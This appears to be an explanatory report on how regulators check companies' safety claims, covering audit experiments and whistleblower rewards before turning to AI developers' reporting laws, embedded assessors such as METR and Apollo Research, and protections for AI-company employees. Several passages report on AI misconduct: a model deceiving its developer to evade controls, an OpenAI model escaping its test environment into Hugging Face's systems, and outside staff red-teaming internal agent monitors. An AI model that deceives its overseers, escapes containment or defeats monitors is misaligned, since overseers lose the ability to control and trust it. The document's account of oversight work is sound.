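Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may also be too short for plants or auditors to start bribing the back-checkers.

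The experiment convinced the regulator, which in 2015 began using software across the state to assign auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials decide who audits whom. The researchers tentatively estimated that the experiment cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

Random assignment would be hard to copy in the FAA's ODA scheme, because unit members are useful partly for knowing their own company's aircraft. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Back-checks would be easier to copy. For example, FAA inspectors could recheck a random sample of the aircraft that unit members have passed.

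### Auditors in global supply chains

Many large brands require their suppliers to undergo audits of working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams found fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- the team had been to that supplier before
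- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was male

Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so differences between the factories may explain some of the pattern. For example, a supplier may fix its worst problems before a team returns. Still, the finding about who pays is consistent with the Gujarat experiment and the PIP breast implant scandal.

The kind of training also seems to matter. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not. A regulator that hires excellent engineers may therefore still have to teach them how to inspect.

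The result on repeat visits supports the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of rotating its resident inspectors. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of many studies, also lists a long relationship with the client as a reason for leniency, along with the chance to sell it other services. But inexperienced teams found less. An agency can rotate inspectors without losing their experience by moving them between sites instead of replacing them with beginners.

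Finding violations is only useful if somebody corrects them. In a separate 2016 paper, Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring program signaled a cooperative approach, and especially when both were true. The regulator's cooperation with Southwest Airlines went too far, but a regulator can be cooperative without excusing an ongoing violation.

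### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Employees often know about wrongdoing long before an inspector does, but it is hard to measure how much of it they reveal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to measure this for 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, then removed small and foreign companies and cases that looked frivolous, such as those that judges had dismissed. For each remaining case, they collected about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud.

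Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, more than any other group Dyck and colleagues single out. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, auditors for 10%, and the SEC for 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by access to information. An employee may come across a fraud while doing her job, but a financial regulator has to go looking for it.

The 17% may be too low, because some journalists and investors may have had secret tips from employees. It also depends on a strict rule for deciding who exposed a fraud first. In the Enron scandal, for example, the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Even so, a regulator that relied only on employees would probably have missed most of these frauds. The study necessarily leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

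Of the cases with named employee whistleblowers, 82% involved an allegation that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave such employees new legal protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so they may have looked too early to see one. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect too much from the similar protection that Congress gave aircraft manufacturers' employees in 2020.

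### Do rewards bring people forward?

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

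This large difference remained after adjusting for other differences between industries. But it comes from a comparison between industries, not an experiment, and health care fraud may be easier for employees to see. Successful whistleblowers in the sample also collected $46.7 million on average, so the result may not hold for modest payments.

The car safety regulator, NHTSA, has a similar scheme. In 2015, Congress authorized it to reward employees and contractors of car manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report serious safety defects or violations of reporting rules. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, NHTSA can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, whistleblowers generally have to use it first.

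Kim Gwang-ho, a longtime Hyundai engineer, received the first award. In 2016, he told NHTSA that Hyundai was doing too little about a fault that could make its engines fail. Hyundai fired him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties over late recalls of about 1.6 million vehicles, including $81 million in cash. NHTSA gave Kim the maximum share in November 2021:

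0.30 × $81 million = $24.3 million

The case shows that a technical insider can help a regulator that is short of engineers. Kim waited five years for the money, and it's unclear from the case whether the prospect of it persuaded him to come forward.

Schemes like this pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, so an engineer whose early warning leads to a cheap, quick fix instead of a large fine may get nothing. The FAA has no such scheme, but 10% to 30% of the $3.1 million in fines it proposed against Boeing in 2025 would have been between about $314,000 and $942,000. Even that might not be enough to compensate an engineer for losing the rest of their career.

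Larger rewards could also discourage managers from telling workers about safety flaws. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which a manager discovers a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to outsiders. Managers share the information when the reward is moderate but may withhold it when the reward is very large, leaving the worker unable to fix or report the flaw. The result is theoretical, and the model doesn't establish whether any existing reward is that large. Still, it gives regulators a reason to watch whether companies start restricting access to safety data after a reward scheme begins.

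### Do companies with busier hotlines get into less trouble?

Many internal reports may mean that a company has many problems, or that its employees trust it enough to speak up. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports that employees and others made to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

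*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. The study found no evidence that heavier use of these systems was associated with more reports to regulators.

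This doesn't prove that reporting systems prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and the companies that used the systems more also tended to be older and more profitable. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells these systems, although the researchers work at universities.

More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety, which mainly means dangers to employees. A system that handles harassment complaints well could still lose an engineer's warning about a flight-control sensor.

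A jump in whistleblower reports from the Saint Lucie nuclear plant turned out to be a sign of trouble, but this need not contradict the study, because workers there were reporting to the regulator and many operators were unwilling to take concerns to their own superiors. Many internal reports and few external ones would be a good sign, provided the company acts on the internal ones. Boeing received 35 reports about its instruction on removing parts but kept answering violations with reminders, so the number of reports alone would have made its system look healthier than it was.

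### Thirty whistleblowers and a proposed AI office

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) study individual whistleblowers to work out how a government office could attract tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). The sample includes John Barnett, the former Boeing quality manager.

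Researching a case typically took between one and a half and three hours. Beri used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organization and the wrongdoing. When the evidence was unclear, he left the field open, so many of the results are ranges. For example, at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have, which gives a range of 57% to 67%.

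At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to claim noble motives, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's and considered what each whistleblower stood to gain. This helps, but they still had to infer motives, sometimes decades later. Harry Markopolos was the only one who may have acted solely for money, and he was right about Madoff.

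Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Martin Bickeboeller at Boeing and the two FAA inspectors in the Southwest case also reported internally first, then externally. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

Only four of the 30 famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. In Dyck and colleagues' study, by contrast, employees withheld their names in 45% of the cases they brought to light. Most of the difference is probably due to how Beri and Baker's sample was chosen, since people rarely become famous for whistleblowing without giving their names. Beri and Baker also suggest that stress led some whistleblowers to make poor decisions about protecting themselves.

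From these cases and other research, they make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the law behind it:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty that results from their tip.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally enforce this without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
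5. Accept anonymous tips, either through a lawyer or on an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicize the program through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
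10. Provide advice to people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation or how to report it.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, unless the penalties are very large, because employees of AI developers may be giving up lucrative careers in a small, tight-knit industry. They also recommend keeping the reward below the penalty, since otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together and split the profit.

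Of these recommendations, the 30 cases best support protection, because so many of the whistleblowers suffered or feared retaliation. The evidence for rewards comes mostly from other research, including a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. Only four whistleblowers in the sample used a legal process that could have paid them.

The cases also provide little evidence about staffing, so Beri and Baker draw on the SEC's experience. They report that the agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift them. That would be about 500 to 830 tips per employee, or two and a half to four hours per tip at 2,000 working hours a year. This may be enough time for a tip about an obvious mistake, but not for one as technical as Markopolos's memo on Madoff.

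The study has important limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. All 30 whistleblowers got their information out, so the sample can't show how they differ from people who failed or stayed silent. The cases are also unusually famous, and nearly three-quarters are American. Even with a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, a result of 57% would be compatible with a true figure from about 39% to 74%.

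### How far do the findings apply to rare accidents?

Pollution is unusually easy to recheck, because a second engineer can put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Checking a finished aircraft for missing bolts is similar, as long as the places where they belong are still visible, so the Gujarat results probably apply fairly well to routine factory inspections.

They apply less well to judgments about a new design. No instrument could have measured whether MCAS was safe, and an independent engineer who had the same incomplete documents as the FAA might well have reached the same conclusion.

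Fraud also differs from most accidents in that somebody usually knows about it. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Findings about these whistleblowers should apply reasonably well to safety scandals that involve deliberate concealment, such as the industrial silicone in PIP's implants or the false inspection records at Tokyo Electric Power. They apply less well to accidents like the loss of the door plug, because rewards can't get people to report a danger they haven't noticed.

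The rarity of major accidents makes it very hard to test whether any reform prevents them. Suppose an industry has one catastrophe every ten years on average, and a reform halves that rate. The chance of getting through the next ten years without a catastrophe would be

e⁻¹ ≈ 37% without the reform

e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 61% with it

A decade without a major accident would be quite likely whether or not the reform had worked, so it would be weak evidence of success. Regulators have to measure more common events, such as how often inspectors miss a known defect or how often a violation recurs after the company says it has fixed the cause. The FAA could test extra unannounced checks by assigning them at random to some of Boeing's 6,800 assembly processes, then comparing how many faults later turn up in each group.

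## Who checks the safety claims of AI developers?

AI developers still do most of the checking themselves. California and the European Union require them to report on their own safety, and New York will from January 2027, but few of the officials who receive these reports could test the claims in them. The closest outside scrutiny comes from small research groups that Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices. These groups have caught errors and found weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. But the companies chose the groups, decide what they see, and can keep much of their evidence from the public.

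### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea behind it. The state trusts developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

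| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What must the largest developers report? | Their safety framework, their assessment of each new model, and summaries of the risks from models they use in-house | Much the same as in California | The model's existence, how they tested it and how they limit its risks |
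| How soon must they report a serious incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives the reports? | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office, part of the European Commission |

The state laws define a serious incident narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, unlike the state laws, doesn't require an incident to have caused actual harm. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model, or has one stolen, must report this as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. But if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt.

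The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The state laws protect employees who speak up, but otherwise rely mainly on information the companies submit.

### Who could test a claim?

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services has long experience examining banks and insurers, but not testing AI models. Both have to recruit from a very small pool. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

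The European AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and policy specialists, and the office's work goes well beyond frontier models. It gets technical help from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and also works with the British government's institute.

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most skilled government body in the field. In 2025 it had a budget of around £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But it is not a regulator, so it can test models before release only if their developers agree. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements and has had far less money, roughly $10 million a year.

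The pay gap between government and industry makes hiring harder. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. Frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much. A 25% supplement like the one Congress allowed for offshore drilling engineers would hardly narrow the gap.

Nonprofits have been able to grow faster. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years.

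More authority for CAISI would not be enough without the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal testing requirement and concludes that it would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

### Auditors by December 31

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

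The companies choose their own auditors and are due to hire them a month before the accord's minimum standards for internal controls, which are expected by January 31, 2027. Auditors normally check a company against a standard, so the first ones may start work without knowing what they are supposed to check.

The words "auditor" and "evaluator" can refer to different kinds of work. One outsider might check whether a company followed its own safety policy, while another might try to make a model misbehave. A developer could hire a competent firm for the first job and still have nobody independent doing the second.

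### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic chose METR and can require redactions to its reports, but it can't veto them.

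This is a clear improvement on the previous terms. Under those terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it, but did neither.

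Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company says it uses evaluators instead of publishing everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The first reason applies to evaluators too, because every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets needs security nearly as strong as the developer's.

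### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four embedded assessors, each with a set task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
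| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, as a pilot |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

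Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works at OpenAI, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, which are the models the public knows least about. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so at least one group outside the company's management will see the results.

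Apollo Research, which specializes in testing for deceptive behavior, works under an unusual restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A resident inspector at a nuclear plant learns a great deal from such conversations. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

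Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, thinks that OpenAI picked credible assessors and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's, which supports his argument. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because its findings are mainly for OpenAI.

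These arrangements can produce useful findings quickly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies employ far more engineers than METR, so the outsiders probably succeeded because they specialized in breaking such systems and had time set aside for it.

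### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's periodic risk reports show in more detail what a skilled outsider can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for August, is 186 pages long and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of one of the report's risk assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

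One section covers the risk that AI will take over or greatly accelerate research, including the research that produces better AI. METR had found serious problems with that section in the previous report, from February. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

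By August, the main question was whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also had the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.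 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal so close to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have found the discrepancy.

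### What METR measured

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 12, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time:

2.5 × 11 ≈ 28 weeks of one person's work

METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

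METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It compared how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose before, and got different answers depending on the method:

- 1.9 times as fast in its main analysis, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8
- between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other reasonable choices
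- 1.4 times when it included other developers' models

The last figure fits the claim of a doubling least well. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models, which would hide some of the acceleration.

Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

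On November 10, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The report may have contributed, but Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

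Anthropic has a good argument for the redactions. If AI is speeding up its research, explaining how would help competitors do the same, and faster AI development is the danger METR was studying. Anthropic also let METR publish conclusions that made Anthropic's August report look worse, which is evidence that it did not redact material simply to protect its reputation.

But readers have to take a lot on trust. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. Readers therefore can't judge the 80% figure. They can see the range from 1.1 to 2.9 but not most of the evidence that led METR to settle on about two. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert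 might have reached a different conclusion.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are and makes it harder for a company to remove something important unnoticed.

Cotra tried to check the estimate from outside, using a simple model. Some of the improvement in AI comes from computing power and the rest from better methods. If overall progress doubled because of better methods alone, researchers must have been finding these about two to three times as fast. If discovering them depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the amount of work must have risen by the square of that:

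2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic staff have informally reported a factor of about 12. The two numbers are close, but this is weak confirmation, because the staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR criticized when it reviewed the February report, and Cotra says her own figure is very uncertain.

### Can an invited assessor be independent?

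Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

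The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. If METR finds a dangerous fault and Anthropic disagrees, METR can publish its conclusion but can't stop a release or compel Anthropic to provide another document. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but much of its work depends on several developers giving it access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

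Gyges raised the objection about closeness in September. It looks weaker since November, when METR published two reports that must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic. Some familiarity also seems hard to avoid, because the people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that build them or with those companies' staff. A regulator that hired these experts would have the same problem, though it could bar them from cases involving friends or former employers.

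### Who would inspect under the federal bills?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require outside inspection of the biggest developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

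The organization would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes first. The developer could still redact the public version, but if officials thought it had removed too much, the Commerce Department would have to review the redactions within 30 days and could read the original. If this rule had applied to METR's report, a government official could have checked whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

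The developer would still choose its inspector, however, as makers of medical devices do in Europe and as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a repeat of an earlier assessment, and these repeats could work like Gujarat's back-checks if officials ordered them often. An inspecting organization could also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the organization a reason to be strict, but being strict could also lose it a very large client.

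The Commerce Department would need its own experts under this system. Officials would have to judge whether an applicant's tests were good enough before granting a license, and revoke the license if advances in technology made those tests obsolete. The bill provides for expert panels to advise them. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who had to make that decision within days would need to understand already how the model works.

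Anthropic's draft bill would leave more to the market. Evaluators would not need a license, according to an October 2026 report in The Next Web on the leaked draft. This would avoid a shortage of approved inspectors like the one that followed Europe's stricter rules for medical devices, but it would remove a government check on evaluators' competence. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would need experts who could explain the danger to a judge.

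A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide what counts after consulting developers and other experts. The bill would create no inspectors, and the department would still depend on each company to recognize and report its own problems.

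The government could also do the inspecting itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Suppose that the government placed ten assessors at each lab and spent $500,000 a year on each of them, including overhead:

5 × 10 × $500,000 = $25 million a year

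That is about half the estimated cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. The staff numbers and costs are assumptions, and the assessors would also need computing power and support specialists. But the total is small enough that hiring looks like a bigger obstacle than the budget. Congress would probably have to exempt these jobs from the ordinary federal pay scale to attract people who could do METR's work.

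## What can an employee of an AI developer report, and to whom?

METR could see what Anthropic's public risk report left out because Anthropic also gave it the private version. When a developer shows outsiders less than that, its employees may be the only people who know what is missing. California now protects some of these employees if they tell the state or federal government, and the European Union protects a wider group. But American law generally doesn't protect an employee who goes to a private group such as METR, even though METR may be better able to check the claim than most officials.

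### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. This works fairly well when an industry has detailed safety rules. For example, a mechanic who finds seven latches on a cargo door can report that the approved design has eight. But a researcher who thinks a model could soon break out of its test environment often has no violation to report, because no law forbids a company from training such a model.

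In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and warned the government. The federal law that covers warnings about dangers applies only to government employees, and most states protect only reports of lawbreaking.

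New York is an exception because its law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state will rely on this law to protect employees of AI companies instead of adding a new protection to the RAISE Act.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

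In 2024, the main obstacle for OpenAI employees was an agreement never to criticize the company, which it asked them to sign when they left. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from telling anyone they had signed it.

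The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from it and said it would not take back vested equity.

That June, 13 people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not speak up about risks. Whistleblower laws did not help them either, because much of what worried them was not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

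- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise
- support open criticism by current and former staff
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the most controversial because it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. Legislators have since adopted parts of the first two requests, but SB 53 and the main federal bill don't include the last.

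Equity still gives developers unusual power over their staff. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often depend on sales that the company organizes and controls. Like an engineer at Boeing, a researcher at an AI company who speaks up may lose the job, but the researcher may also lose most of the pay already earned from it.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the law that makes developers report on their own safety, protects two overlapping groups.

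Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 to the government. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports one of these violations doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, treats this wider range of reportable problems as the law's major success.

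Only "covered employees" have protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says the courts may have to decide who fits this definition. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

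The danger also has to be very large. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
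- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It also points out that employees in a new field can rarely calculate how many people a fault might kill, so the threshold may deter them from reporting. SB 53 does protect covered employees who report foreseeable harm that hasn't happened, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes such harm. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the law offers no protection before harm occurs, which is wrong for these employees.

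Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. California's general whistleblower law also lets any employee report a violation to other government agencies. Neither law mentions journalists or private safety groups.

If a developer fires a covered employee for making a protected report, the court applies the same burden of proof as under the aviation law AIR21. A judge can issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues, and must consider whether the firing would discourage other employees from speaking up.

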